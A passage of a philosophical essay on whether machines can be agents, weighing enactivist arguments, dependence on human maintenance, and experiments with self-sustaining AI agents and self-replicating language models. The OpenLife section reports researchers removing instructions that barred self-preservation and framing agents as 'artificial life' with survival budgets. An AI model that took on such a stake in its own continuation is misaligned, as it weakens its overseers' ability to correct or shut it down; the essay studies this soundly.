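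That is a strange description of an assistant with access to the web and an inbox. It can't see Maria's plans, and it may have to work out which Thursday Ana means. Its input does come in a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but *E. coli* also has only a handful of receptor types. Jaeger would reply that the cell makes its own receptors, while people design the machine's encoding. That may be true, but it repeats the argument from autopoiesis.

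Jaeger also wrote in 2023 that AI had made very little progress in 70 years on problems such as common sense and ambiguity. Barandiaran and Almendros list several tests of common sense that language models have since passed or made obsolete, including some designed to be especially hard for them. Jaeger can call these results mimicry, but if no performance could count as more than mimicry, his conclusion doesn't depend on what machines can do and rests only on the argument from self-manufacture.

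Even that argument doesn't rule out artificial agents. Jaeger accepts that software can simulate self-production, for example with programs that rewrite their own rules, but he thinks any such simulation would leave out something essential. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

### From staying alive to looking ahead

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that self-maintenance is necessary for biological agency but not sufficient. They separate four conditions that other writers often combine:

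- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints it depends on, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
- Goal-directedness: it tends to stay in, or return to, conditions in which it can survive.
- Agency: it uses an internal organisation that it maintains itself to adjust its dealings with the environment in light of what may happen next.
- Open-endedness: it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success for it.

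They connect agency with self-maintenance through time. An enzyme acts on one timescale and wears out on another, and the cell has to replace it before it fails. A system that survives this way must already prepare for the future in a very simple sense. It becomes an agent when this kind of preparation also guides its behaviour toward its surroundings.

Systems don't have to meet the four conditions in a fixed order. A machine can pursue a goal people assigned to it without being autonomous. A virus by itself can't regenerate what it needs to continue, but inside a host it takes part in processes that look much more like agency.

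López-Díaz and Gershenson say that current AI has impressive skills but lacks closure, has no stake in its own survival and doesn't produce its own interpreters, the parts that connect a signal to a response. But they call closure "substrate-neutral", so in their view a non-living synthetic system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had norms based on its survival and could look ahead in the way they describe.

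They also propose a way to test for closure. Researchers would:

1. choose the behaviour to explain and a boundary for the system
2. separate lasting constraints from the faster processes they channel
3. map which parts produce, repair or regulate which others
4. disturb each constraint to see whether it matters to the behaviour
5. interrupt a constraint to see whether the system restores it without outside help
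6. repeat the analysis with other boundaries and timescales.

If someone shears off a bacterium's flagella, the long filaments that propel it, the bacterium grows new ones. If someone deletes a script that a coding assistant uses, the assistant may be able to write a replacement, but if its chip fails, it depends on a technician. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting such results as a profile rather than a yes or no.

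One of their measures, the semantic closure index, gives the proportion of a system's interpreters that the system itself produces or maintains:

SCI = Σ(weight × internal × functional) ÷ Σ(weight).

The weight reflects how much an interpreter matters to survival. "Internal" is 1 if the system produces or maintains the interpreter and 0 if it doesn't. "Functional" is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the connection between signal and response, and otherwise 0. Suppose a robot has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and can repair only the last. Its index is

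2 ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.2.

A high score wouldn't be enough to establish agency. They also want evidence that sensing and action shape each other, and that the system looks ahead. To test whether it looks ahead, researchers would check whether the system's internal state helps predict how well it will cope later, and then whether disrupting that state makes it cope worse.

López-Díaz and Gershenson describe these measures as preliminary, and their applications to slime moulds, nervous systems and other cases are predictions rather than results. The choice of boundary could also change the answer a great deal. For example, a data centre is much better at repairing itself if we count its technicians as part of it.

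### Must an agent be alive?

Agency on Earth probably first appeared with living things, but that doesn't mean only living things can have it. Animals' eyes formed images long before cameras did, yet cameras form images too. But some processes that began with life can only happen in living things. Healing is something a living body does, so a slashed tyre doesn't heal, however well someone repairs it. To conclude that only living things can be agents, we need a reason to think that agency is more like healing than like forming an image.

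Starting from biology doesn't settle which things are agents. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2020) builds on Maturana and Varela and treats cognition as a property of all living organisms. But it also describes nature as a network of agents, including elementary particles, that exchange information.

The enactive reason can be put as an argument:

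- Something acts only if its behaviour can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.
- Only a system that must keep itself in existence has a standard of its own.
- Only living things must keep themselves in existence.
- So only living things act.

The first premise rules out the tests based on prediction and intervention, because those tests allow a goal to come from anywhere. Enactivists accept this result because they think the tests can't distinguish a system's own goals from goals that an observer reads into it. Their worry is reasonable, since an observer could say that a broken thermostat "wants" to output 20 degrees.

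The second premise is harder to defend. A bacterium will die without food, but that alone doesn't show that food is good for it. A candle flame goes out without wax, and few people would say that wax is good for the flame. Adaptivity explains part of the difference, because the bacterium responds to the shortage. A thermostat also responds to the cold, but its survival doesn't depend on the result. An enactivist can say that a norm requires both a response and a stake in the result, and that only organisms have both. This proposal is coherent and sorts the familiar cases well, but someone who thinks a learned goal is enough for agency has no other reason to accept it.

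People also pursue goals that conflict with survival. A hunger striker who refuses a meal succeeds by his own standard, even though he fails by the standard of metabolism. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefits to offspring and relatives, and treats human suicide as a curious exception. A hunger strike on behalf of strangers is hard to explain either way. The striker is surely acting, so at least some of an agent's standards don't come from the need to stay alive.

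López-Díaz and Gershenson allow for a synthetic agent that isn't alive, so they reject the third premise, at least as a permanent truth. Someone could insist that a machine able to regenerate itself in this way would be alive, but then "agency requires life" would no longer exclude machines. If we grant its view of norms, the biological account establishes at most that an agent needs a kind of organisation that organisms have and present-day computers lack.

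### Habits that sustain themselves

Enactivists have their own explanation of the hunger striker. Barandiaran and Almendros say that self-maintenance doesn't have to be metabolic. A habit can also sustain itself, because exercising it makes it easier to exercise again. A violinist who practises every day plays well and enjoys it, so she goes on practising. If she stops for ten years, she loses much of her skill.

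A person's habits also support one another. The violinist's practice keeps her in a quartet, and the quartet gives her a reason to practise. Barandiaran and Almendros think that such a network makes up a psychological identity, which has norms of its own. In their example, one of them identifies as a philosopher, wants to make a good contribution and therefore struggles to get the lines of their paper about ChatGPT right. Metabolism does not require the paper to be well written. Similarly, a hunger striker may be preserving his identity as a campaigner while harming his body.

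If habits can ground agency, a machine might not need a metabolism to be an agent. In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran published a simulation of a robot whose patterns of movement grew stronger when it repeated them and faded when it didn't. Some patterns kept themselves going this way. The robot was far too simple to have anything like a person's identity, but the simulation showed that a habit can be precarious in a system with no cells.

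A language model with fixed weights doesn't have habits in this sense. If nobody writes to it in French for a year, its French will be just as good as before. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because successful ways of responding become more likely. But the reward sustains this behaviour, which may disappear if engineers change the reward. Rewards probably help to sustain human habits too, as applause does for the violinist.

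An assistant that keeps notes could come closer still. Suppose Ana's assistant writes down that she likes cheerful emails, reads the note before each message and later takes its own cheerful messages as evidence of her style. Suppose too that the program deletes any note the assistant hasn't used for a month. The cheerfulness would then last only because the assistant kept acting on the note, whether or not Ana liked cheerful emails.

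One such loop is much less than a network of habits that amounts to an identity. Barandiaran and Almendros also stress the importance of a body that moves, senses the results and moves again, and they doubt that systems like today's language models will ever have a living body. Yet they think variations on the current design could bring a system's operations closer to living action, and they leave open the possibility of "a genuine digital agency". On the habit account, a machine with such agency would need many patterns of behaviour that supported one another and would fade without use. It could have these even if people still paid for its electricity and replaced its chips.

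## What dependence on human maintenance shows

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model is an individual partly because people have to keep it in existence. Many people who have never heard of enactivism think this dependence settles the matter by itself. Their argument goes like this:

- Computers persist only because people supply energy, repair the hardware and update the software.
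- Whatever persists only through the work of others is not an agent.
- So computers are not agents.

The argument has the advantage of not depending on how well computers perform, since a more capable model still needs electricity. But each premise combines several claims, some of which are false.

### What keeps a large model running

People have to keep the service that runs Ana's assistant going, but some of the assistant's parts need very little upkeep. A spare chip can lie in a drawer for years and still work. The file of weights uses no power while nobody reads it, though disks eventually fail, so anyone who wants to keep the file makes copies.

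Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) lists what AI models physically need: buildings, power grids, cooling, cabling, water, and equipment that someone must install and maintain. Without power the service stops at once, and without cooling the chips soon have to slow down or switch off.

Updates are different, because programs don't wear out. A computer with no network connection can run the same program for decades. *TrainMover* (2024) mentions bug fixes, urgent security patches and new versions of firmware (the software built into a device) as reasons for frequent maintenance. These keep a system secure and compatible with the hardware and software around it. A model that nobody updated would keep answering as before, but its information about current events would become increasingly outdated. So the claim about updating is false if it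 means that software can't persist without updates.

Hardware wears out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, or one about every 2.8 hours, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. But staff had to make significant interventions only three times. Automation dealt with the rest, and useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the time.

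Interruptions were this frequent because there were so many chips. The record works out at one unexpected interruption for every

54 × 24 × 16,384 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 hours

of running time per chip, or nearly six years. A machine with eight chips could expect its first after almost nine months, if answering requests is about as hard on the hardware as training. If everyone at the data centre went home and the electricity somehow stayed on, Ana's assistant might keep working for months.

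Other teams had to do more by hand than Meta, whose three interventions were not typical of the industry. For the models in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone had to queue a new job after every error. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week. The K2 team kept four spare machines, swapped one in when a machine failed, and restarted from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Of the failures that *L4* (2025) examined, 89.9 per cent required people to go through the logs in detail.

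ByteDance has since automated much of this work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identified 38,236 failures with clear symptoms and 5,948 without them in three months. The system removes a whole group of suspect machines rather than searching for the exact fault, replaces them with spares that have already passed their checks, and restores an earlier version of the code if a recent change seems to have caused the failure. One job on 9,600 chips ran for three months, and up to 97 per cent of that time was productive. But people also stopped jobs 9,582 times to change the code or data, which accounted for 17.3 per cent of all incidents. Most of these stops had little to do with upkeep and happened because the engineers were still working out how to make the model.

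Restarting a job doesn't repair the broken machine. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google makes those repairs. It cites estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes. At Google, monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline, and a series of tests then runs for many hours. An AI model predicts which of the machine's more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty. The system then prescribes a repair, such as unplugging a processor and plugging it back in. If that doesn't work, the processor is replaced, and then the motherboard. A technician carries out each step, and the machine goes back for testing. If several rounds fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

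When this model replaced hand-written rules, the share of cases diagnosed automatically rose from 83.1 to 93.9 per cent on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, and from 72.9 to 82.8 per cent on machines with one of Google's own chips. Wen and colleagues look forward to "self-healing" data centres, but for now people still make the repairs. The model also learned to diagnose from the technicians' past repairs and from experts' labels.

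Meta is testing robots for some of the manual work. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, two-armed robots handle cables in Iowa under human supervision, and Meta is testing another robot in Ohio on jobs such as reseating components. Workers complain that the robots spend too long charging their batteries. tbreak reports that one inspection robot's camera can't tell red indicator lights from green, so people still do some of the checks.

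A data centre in orbit would have to rely on robots much more than one on the ground. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design in which robots do the routine servicing and some robots recover or replace others. People would still control or supervise many of the robots, and spare parts would arrive as cargo.

The premise about computers is therefore mostly true of a large model in service, because people supply its power and do most of its physical repairs, not because they update it. But software already detects faults, isolates machines and restarts work, so the system is not wholly passive.

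### Five things that depend on others

According to the other premise, nothing that persists only through the work of others is an agent. A woman whose breathing muscles are paralysed by a spinal injury needs nurses to feed her and would die within minutes if her ventilator stopped. She can still write her memoirs using a device that tracks her eyes, and writing a book is as clearly an action as breaking a window to reach the latch. Her ventilator may draw current from the same grid as Ana's assistant, and technicians have to service it too.

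A patient who would die without nursing still acts when she writes her memoirs, even though, as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, the nursing is not her own action. So the premise that something maintained by others is not an agent is false if it covers everything that would perish without supplies from others.

An infant also needs other people for food, warmth and protection. It turns its head toward the breast, sucks, and cries when it is hungry. Some children will always need care, and they suck and cry in the same way, which weakens the reply that the infant will one day look after itself. The case counts against anyone who accepts that cats and spiders act but excludes computers because of their upkeep. It won't persuade someone who thinks acting requires reasons, since an infant probably has none.

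Dependence on other organisms is normal for the head louse, and it still does things, at least in the sense in which a spider does. So the defender can't give the answer they might give about the patient and the infant, that members of the species normally look after themselves. The louse is an obligate parasite, meaning that it can't live without a host, and its only hosts are people. It feeds on blood several times a day and dies within a day or two of leaving the scalp. While on the scalp, it crawls about, grips hairs and glues its eggs to them.

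We could limit the premise to things that others maintain on purpose, since nobody means to keep lice alive. The premise would then no longer rule out the louse as an agent, but it would still rule out the patient. It would also make agency depend oddly on other people's intentions. If a family decided to keep its lice as pets, they would no longer count as agents, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

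A seedless watermelon depends on people in another way. It can't produce fertile seed, so breeders make new seed by crossing two other kinds of watermelon. Once a seed sprouts, the plant takes up water, turns its leaves to the light and grows over damaged tissue. The plants need people to reproduce, but each one largely keeps itself alive.

In *Some Thoughts on Agency*, Nardi puts bred, cloned and genetically modified organisms in a separate category from those that evolved without human intention. She still treats living things in general as agents that strive to meet their needs, and one of her examples is a plant reaching for the sun. A mule is a clearer example for anyone who doubts that a plant does anything. Mules are almost always sterile, and nearly every mule exists because someone bred a donkey with a horse, but a mule that refuses to cross a bridge is certainly doing something.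 So the premise also fails if it says that agents can't owe their existence to people's plans.

List holds that companies are literally agents, yet a company persists only because people work for it. The defender can reply that the employees are part of the company, so the company persists through its own work. But technicians could be part of a larger system in the same way. Abbott makes this point in *Emergence Explained* about the ship of Theseus, whose original wood was all eventually replaced through repairs. The ship can't sustain itself alone, but the ship and the process of maintaining it together can, by drawing energy and workers from the surrounding society. Abbott counts this combination as an autonomous entity.

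Barandiaran and Almendros come close to this view of ChatGPT. They mention the people who curate its data and make its answers safer, often for low pay, and say that hundreds of human and non-human lives shape and look after the system. They think this work helps make the system what it is. If we draw a company's boundary widely enough to make it self-maintaining, we can also draw one around a data centre and its staff. The computer alone would still depend on people, as would a company's letterhead and bank account. The company case therefore defeats the premise only for someone who accepts that companies are agents and doesn't count their employees as parts of them.

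### Supplies, repair, making and goals

"Dependence" refers to at least four relations in these examples. A thing can depend on others for supplies, for repair, for being made, and for having goals.

| | Where its supplies come from | What repairs it | How it came to exist | Where its goals come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on a ventilator | Hospital staff and machines | Her own body, with medical help | Her parents, then her own growth | Herself |
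| Infant | Its parents | Its own body | Its parents, then its own growth | Its own needs |
| Head louse | A human host | Its own body | Other lice, then its own growth | Its own needs, if a louse has goals |
| Seedless watermelon | Soil, sun and perhaps a hose | Its own tissues | Breeders, then its own growth | Its own needs, if a plant has goals |
| Company | Customers, investors and suppliers | Its staff | Its founders | Its founders, directors and members |
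| Ana's assistant | The grid and the cooling system | Technicians, helped by software | Engineers and a training procedure | Mostly Ana and the developer |

Dependence on outside supplies can't distinguish agents from other things. Every organism takes in energy from outside, and patients, infants and lice get theirs through the activity of others. Computers' need for electricity is the fact people mention most often, but it is the least useful for showing that computers aren't agents.

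Being made by others doesn't separate computers from living agents either, because mules are also made by others. A mule does build its own body from a single cell, whereas a chip leaves the factory complete. But a defender of the distinction who relies on this difference is now arguing about whether a thing produces itself rather than who made it.

Goals matter more than dependence on maintenance. Nardi distinguishes agency based on a being's own needs from delegated agency, which carries out someone else's intentions. She also grants a volcano a kind of agency, because it produces effects that nobody intended, so her question is what sort of agency a thing has. The assistant would clearly have the delegated sort. Someone who thinks every agent needs at least one goal of its own could therefore deny that the assistant is an agent, and none of the five cases would refute them.

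Who maintains a thing has little to do with who supplies its goals. A lawnmower that ran on sunlight and replaced its own blades could still cut whichever lawn its owner chose. A prisoner depends on the guards for food, heat and medical care, but may spend every day planning to escape from them. His dependence gives the guards a way to control him, but his plans are still his own. To judge whether a computer has its own goals, we need to know where those goals came from, and its dependence on people for power doesn't show that.

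The remaining difference is repair. The patient, the infant, the louse and the watermelon largely repair themselves, and the assistant hardly does. A defender of the maintenance criterion therefore needs a narrower premise, that a thing is not an agent if others do nearly all of its repair. None of the living cases is a counterexample to this premise, which makes the assistant's reliance on technicians matter more than its reliance on electricity.

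An imaginary case gives some reason to doubt the narrower premise. Suppose the patient's cells lose their ability to replace worn proteins and mend their membranes, and doctors invent a machine that does both for her every night. In the morning she goes on with her memoirs. She remembers what she wanted to say, crosses out a bad sentence and writes a better one. If the premise is true, she stopped acting when the machine took over, although nothing in her reasons or her writing has changed.

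An enactivist could answer that the machine has become part of her, but by the same reasoning technicians might become part of a computer. Someone who bases agency on habits that sustain themselves could agree that she still acts. The example is far from anything medicine can do, and a defender may reasonably distrust our judgement about it. They must still explain why the source of the repairs should matter so much when the person seems to be doing everything she did before.

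### The patient's cells

The defender can reply that the real patient's ventilator only moves air. Her blood carries the oxygen to her cells, which use it to release energy from food, replace their proteins and pump salts across their membranes. Her skin renews itself and her cuts heal. Hospital staff keep up the conditions in which her body maintains itself, while technicians have to maintain the computer itself, because the current flowing through a chip doesn't rebuild a failed transistor.

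This difference is real, and it lets the defender deny that the patient and the computer depend on others in the same way. But self-maintaining cells are not enough for agency, because things that don't act can have them too. Surgeons can keep a donated heart beating for hours in a box that pumps warm blood through it. Its cells go on maintaining themselves, but the heart isn't acting in the sense that the patient is when she writes her memoir. Her cells aren't writing the memoir either, since none of them has any concept of one.

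A defender of the argument from dependence can say that self-maintenance is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The defender then has to explain why it is necessary, and the fact that computers need technicians doesn't explain that. The enactive account offers a reason, which is that only a system that maintains itself has its own standard of success. Computers' need for repair counts against their agency only for someone who accepts this reason. The argument from dependence is therefore not a separate argument against computer agency, because it depends on the theory that agents must maintain themselves and shares that theory's problems.

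### Who pays the energy bill

Abbott's point about energy suggests another way to understand what computers lack. He writes, "Software does not have to pay its energy bill; the rest of nature does." He complains that computer scientists treat programs as if they needed no energy, when every program runs on a computer that does, a fact to which the program has no access.

Abbott connects this with a contrast between natural and artificial things. A hurricane uses some of its energy to keep itself going. As moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which maintains the pressure difference that draws up more air. When the energy runs out, the hurricane ceases to exist. A digital watch also needs energy to work, but it is still a watch when its battery is flat. As with most machines, the energy passing through it does nothing to hold it together.

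Providing for one's own upkeep in this sense is a weak requirement, though. Abbott uses "agent" for any autonomous entity, including the hurricane, which does nothing to avoid cold water or dry land, where it will die out. It lacks something like Di Paolo's adaptivity. A system has the broader ability, which we can call sensitivity to upkeep, if its behaviour responds to changes in its supplies or condition.

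A thing can be sensitive to its own condition or dependent on others without being both, though the two are easy to confuse. An infant depends on its parents for nearly everything and is very sensitive to its own condition, and its crying helps keep it alive by bringing them to it. The file of weights can last for years without attention and is sensitive to nothing. Many people who point to the electricity bill may have this insensitivity in mind, more than the fact that someone else pays for Ana's assistant. The assistant would write the same email to Maria whether the data centre had power for another year or another minute.

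That suggests a better premise than the original: a thing is not an agent if nothing it does responds to what it needs to keep going. This fits the earlier cases, since the patient can call a nurse when she is short of breath, the louse moves to where it can feed, the watermelon grows roots toward water, and a company cuts its spending when cash runs low.

However, the requirement would be too strong as a condition on each action. A man may sit reading by a faulty heater, unable to see or smell the carbon monoxide building up. Nothing he does responds to the danger, but he still turns the pages on purpose. The defender would have to say that an agent needs some sensitivity to its upkeep in general, even if a particular action doesn't involve any. The man passes that test, because he also gets hungry and puts on a jumper when he is cold.

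But it is hard to see what this general sensitivity contributes to turning the page. If it provides the standard by which his actions succeed or fail, this is the enactive account of norms again. If it is just another useful ability, like planning or learning, a system could lack it and still have many of the others.

The revised premise also wouldn't exclude all computers. A laptop dims its screen when the battery is low, and many robot vacuum cleaners return to their docks to recharge. Abbott wrote that no artificial entity procures its own energy, whereas all natural autonomous entities except plants do. The vacuum cleaner does procure its own energy in a modest way, though someone else pays for the electricity. A defender of the premise could call this a fixed response that an engineer installed, like the switch in a thermostat. We could test that by making one dock stop charging the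 robot. If the robot learned to use another, it would be adapting to a change in its supply, much as the mouse adapts to the ice.

Ana's assistant could become sensitive to its upkeep too. Engineers could add a line to its input that reports how much backup power the data centre has left. The assistant might then save its notes and put off long jobs when the number fell. An AI system that had to buy its own computing time from a budget would even receive something like an energy bill. Neither system would depend any less on the power company or the technicians.

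## Machines built to sustain themselves

Several research groups have tried to build machines that do part of their own upkeep. If one of these machines maintained itself completely, the argument from human maintenance would no longer apply to it, and enactivists would have to decide whether it was an agent. None has come close. Each project copies something organisms do, such as living within an energy supply, reproducing or growing, and relies on people for the rest.

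### Six agents on an allowance

In March 2026, researchers in Japan started the first of six AI agents that had no assigned task and were supposed to keep themselves running on the open internet. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened over about twelve weeks.

Each agent is a system built around a language model. Two used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that ran locally. The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the programs around it store the agent's memories as a network of statements. The agent also writes files about who it is and how it should act. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, and the system gives the model those files each time.

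The researchers call the agents' budget a metabolism. The program deducts the cost of every call to the model, and an agent with nothing left counts as dead. The starting balance was 600 dollars, and the agents were supposed to earn whatever they needed after that.

The budget did affect how the agents behaved. Early on, the heartbeat woke one agent, which later took the name sami, every five minutes through the night. Each waking cost a few cents, so most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. As money ran short, the agents saved, waited, became more selective or changed their strategy. They were more sensitive to upkeep than Ana's assistant is.

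No agent earned enough to keep itself running, however. Many websites required a phone number or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The agents' posts got little response, and platforms blocked several of their ways of making money. Their balances ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day.

Both sums were probably for each agent rather than for the group. The agent sami keeps a blog, and samiopenlife, in *What $15 a Day Buys You*, describes the 15 dollars as sami's own budget. sami openlife, in *$600 to Live*, likewise describes 600 dollars as sami's money for thirty days. But a language model generated these posts about itself, and they are unreliable about money. *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, on samiopenlife, puts sami's spending at about 2,370 dollars by 6 June. The starting balance and 29 days of allowance would come to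 less than half of that:

600 + 29 × 15 = 1,035 dollars.

The accounts of sami's income don't quite match either. The blog mentions 50 dollars for building a bot for an early client. Masumori and colleagues count a later sale as the first income any of the agents earned on its own, outside a task the researchers had assigned. Around day 85, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a short book sami had compiled from twenty of its essays, which covers eight hours at 15 dollars a day. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, by samiopenlife, reports an eleventh sale on 12 August. If every copy cost 5 dollars, the books had brought in 55 dollars by then, less than four days' allowance.

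People supplied money, and the researchers also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues say that much of this help was necessary because an agent can't yet obtain an identity or a wallet on its own. All six agents, including the one that ran locally, also relied on models that large companies had trained.

### The new instructions

Masumori and colleagues also examined whether the agents would start things by themselves. They looked at about 10,500 messages the agents posted on Discord, a chat service, and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. Almost all the messages were reactions to people or other agents at first, but most were spontaneous by the end.

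However, the researchers had changed the agents' standing instructions in late April. The instructions in OpenClaw, the software they built the system on, described each agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers replaced this with a description of each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply.

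A language model told that it is a living thing will probably write more like one. Masumori and colleagues accept that the new wording plausibly caused much of the change, and that they can't separate its effect from those of their other changes to the setup. They kept adding tools and programs throughout, sometimes at the agents' suggestion. The agents could also find out about the experiment, which may have prompted some of what they wrote about themselves. The measure is also weakened by counting a message as spontaneous even if the agent sends it only because a timer has just woken it.

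The agents did become easier to tell apart by what they produced without an incoming message. These outputs overlapped almost completely in early April but formed distinct clusters by mid-May. In conversation on Discord, the agents continued to sound alike. Masumori and colleagues attribute the clusters to the agents developing different concerns, rather than stable personalities. Having different concerns is also much less than the individuality that Barandiaran and Almendros require, since two newspapers can have different concerns without either one producing itself.

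Masumori and colleagues conclude that the agents do not yet sustain themselves, and they do not claim closure or autopoiesis for them. They blame both the agents' design and an internet built for people. In their experience, a language model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to keep itself going. They propose, among other things, having one part of the system set concrete tasks for another.

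### An agent whose health only falls

OpenLife changed too many things at once to show what the budget contributed. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a much simpler agent in a simulation, so that they could change one thing at a time. They were interested in whether what an agent says can matter to the agent's own future. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann had argued in 2024 that human language depends on embodiment, participation and precariousness. Chen and Chen turn these into three conditions that an artificial system can meet:

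- Embodiment: the system has a lasting state that limits what it can do and changes as a result of what it does.
- Linguistic participation: the system and a partner respond to what the other expresses, and this affects their later exchanges.
- Precariousness: the system's ability to continue can decline or fail, this depends partly on what the system does, and the danger affects its later behaviour.

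A chatbot without memory meets none of these conditions. An assistant that keeps notes about its user meets only the condition of linguistic participation.

Chen and Chen's own agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in a polite or a businesslike tone. The agent can refuse in silence, refuse and ask for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and ask for protection in return. The partner then protects the agent or doesn't. The partners follow scripts and the agent's sentences are fixed, so the agent learns only which of the four responses to choose.

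Each encounter includes four steps of ageing, which do one point of damage each unless the partner protects the agent. Answering does 1.75 points of damage in any case, and asking for protection without answering does 0.25. All damage grows as health falls, and is nearly twice as great when the agent is close to death. At full health, silence costs about 4 points. If p is the chance that an answer will bring protection, answering does less damage on average when

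1.75 + 4 × (1 − p) < 4,

which means that p must be above about 0.44. The agent therefore benefits from learning which response works with which partner and tone.

In one version of the simulation, partners tended to reward an appeal after a polite request and an exchange after a businesslike one, and in another they did the opposite. After 60 encounters, the agents in the two versions had learned opposite habits. Agents that used what they had learned about tone and particular partners lived 5 to 6 per cent longer than those that ignored it.

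To find out what precariousness contributed, Chen and Chen saved the state of 400 experienced agents and continued each one under three sets of rules. Under the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. Under the second, the agent suffered damage within a round, but its health returned to the saved level before the next. Under the third, its health never changed. Under the second and third, agents collected points for gaining protection instead.

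Under all three rules, choosing the response that suited the partners raised the chance of protection by about 0.3. The benefit lasted only until the end of the round when health returned to its saved level, but carried into the next round when damage accumulated. The agent's health influenced its choices only when damage accumulated, and the effect was small. The probabilities of its four responses shifted by less than 0.02 in total between high and low health.

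Some of this follows from the design. An advantage in health can't last into the next round if the program restores everyone's health first. The points in the other two versions also had nothing to do with health, so those agents had no reason to consider it. The experiment is more useful for showing that an agent can learn language, influence a partner and suffer damage without being precarious. Chen and Chen add that calling something "damage" or "death" doesn't make a system an agent.

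Chen and Chen's conditions are easy to meet in a simulation. They list six earlier systems that qualify, including one with four language-model agents, each of which loses power every turn and shuts down permanently when it runs out, unless others give it more. They acknowledge that a system would meet a stronger standard if it produced itself and its own organisation generated its norms. Their agent uses a formula they wrote to convert its health into expected remaining life, then chooses the response that it predicts will give it the longest remaining life.

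### Models that produce new models

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried to give language models the ability to reproduce. On one definition, life is a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in how many descendants individuals leave. One objection is that a language model isn't self-sustaining, because it depends on machines and code it doesn't make. Hintze replies that no organism makes everything it needs. People need a mate to reproduce and food containing amino acids their bodies can't produce. A virus relies on its host for almost everything, including the machinery that copies it. Hintze's models similarly depend on a surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box.

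The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself without inspecting its own parts. It needs a description of itself that it uses twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as something to copy into it. In Hintze's version, the description is a short text called the genome:

1. The box prompts a small model with the words "Let there be life!"
2. The model writes out the genome one character at a time.
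3. The box runs the genome as a program, which creates and trains a new model.
4. The new model learns to write out the same genome when it receives the same prompt.

The model's occasional mistakes in step 2 are mutations. The first working genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. In three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the rest had errors that broke the program. When Hintze added comments that the program ignored, a harmless misspelling appeared in one model's comments, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it.

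Selection also worked. Hintze started a population of 100 from an ancestor that copied itself badly and gave each model 40 units of computing. The ancestor used 15.6 units to develop and 1 more for each offspring, so it could produce 24. About 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, 92 per cent were, mainly because of two mutations. Accurate copiers spread because they left more descendants that worked, without Hintze scoring any model on its copying.

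The box supplied nearly everything else. It ran the programs, drew each character from the model's predictions, divided up the computing and kept every model in an isolated directory. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger language model, wrote the first genomes and the box itself. The method also works poorly for larger models. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion weights teach a new one from 2 billion tokens of its own writing, which took about two days on a powerful rented chip. The new model copied the genome well, but on a set of benchmarks it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did.

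Hintze's reply answers the objection that a replicator must build everything it uses. The same reasoning supports the earlier conclusion that something can need outside supplies and still be an agent. But it doesn't show that these models maintain themselves. A bacterium repairs its membrane and looks for food between divisions, while one of Hintze's models writes some text and takes no further part in the process. Even if the lineage lasts, no individual model does anything to keep itself going. Reproduction isn't necessary for agency either, since a mule is an agent even if it has no descendants.

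In one experiment, reproduction worked against the ability to change. Hintze let some models copy their weights directly, with small random changes, instead of training a new model each time. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that made the changes. Models with this mutation copied themselves exactly, which organisms can't do. Because the exact copies avoided harmful mutations, they took over, and evolution stopped.

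### Growing robots and living chips

Unlike software, a self-sustaining robot has to build a body. *Robot Metabolism* (2024), from a team at Columbia University, describes robots made of bars, called Truss Links, that join into larger structures. The structures can grow by adding bars from their surroundings or from other robots, and can reassemble themselves if an impact knocks them apart. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot helped a flat arrangement of bars fold into another tetrahedron.

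"Metabolism" fits this better than it fits a budget, because the bars become part of the robot, like the bread in Jonas's comparison. But the robot can't make a bar from raw material the way a cell makes a protein, so it depends on people to keep supplying finished ones. In every physical experiment, a person also decided what the robots did, using a keyboard to send commands or start prepared sequences of movements.

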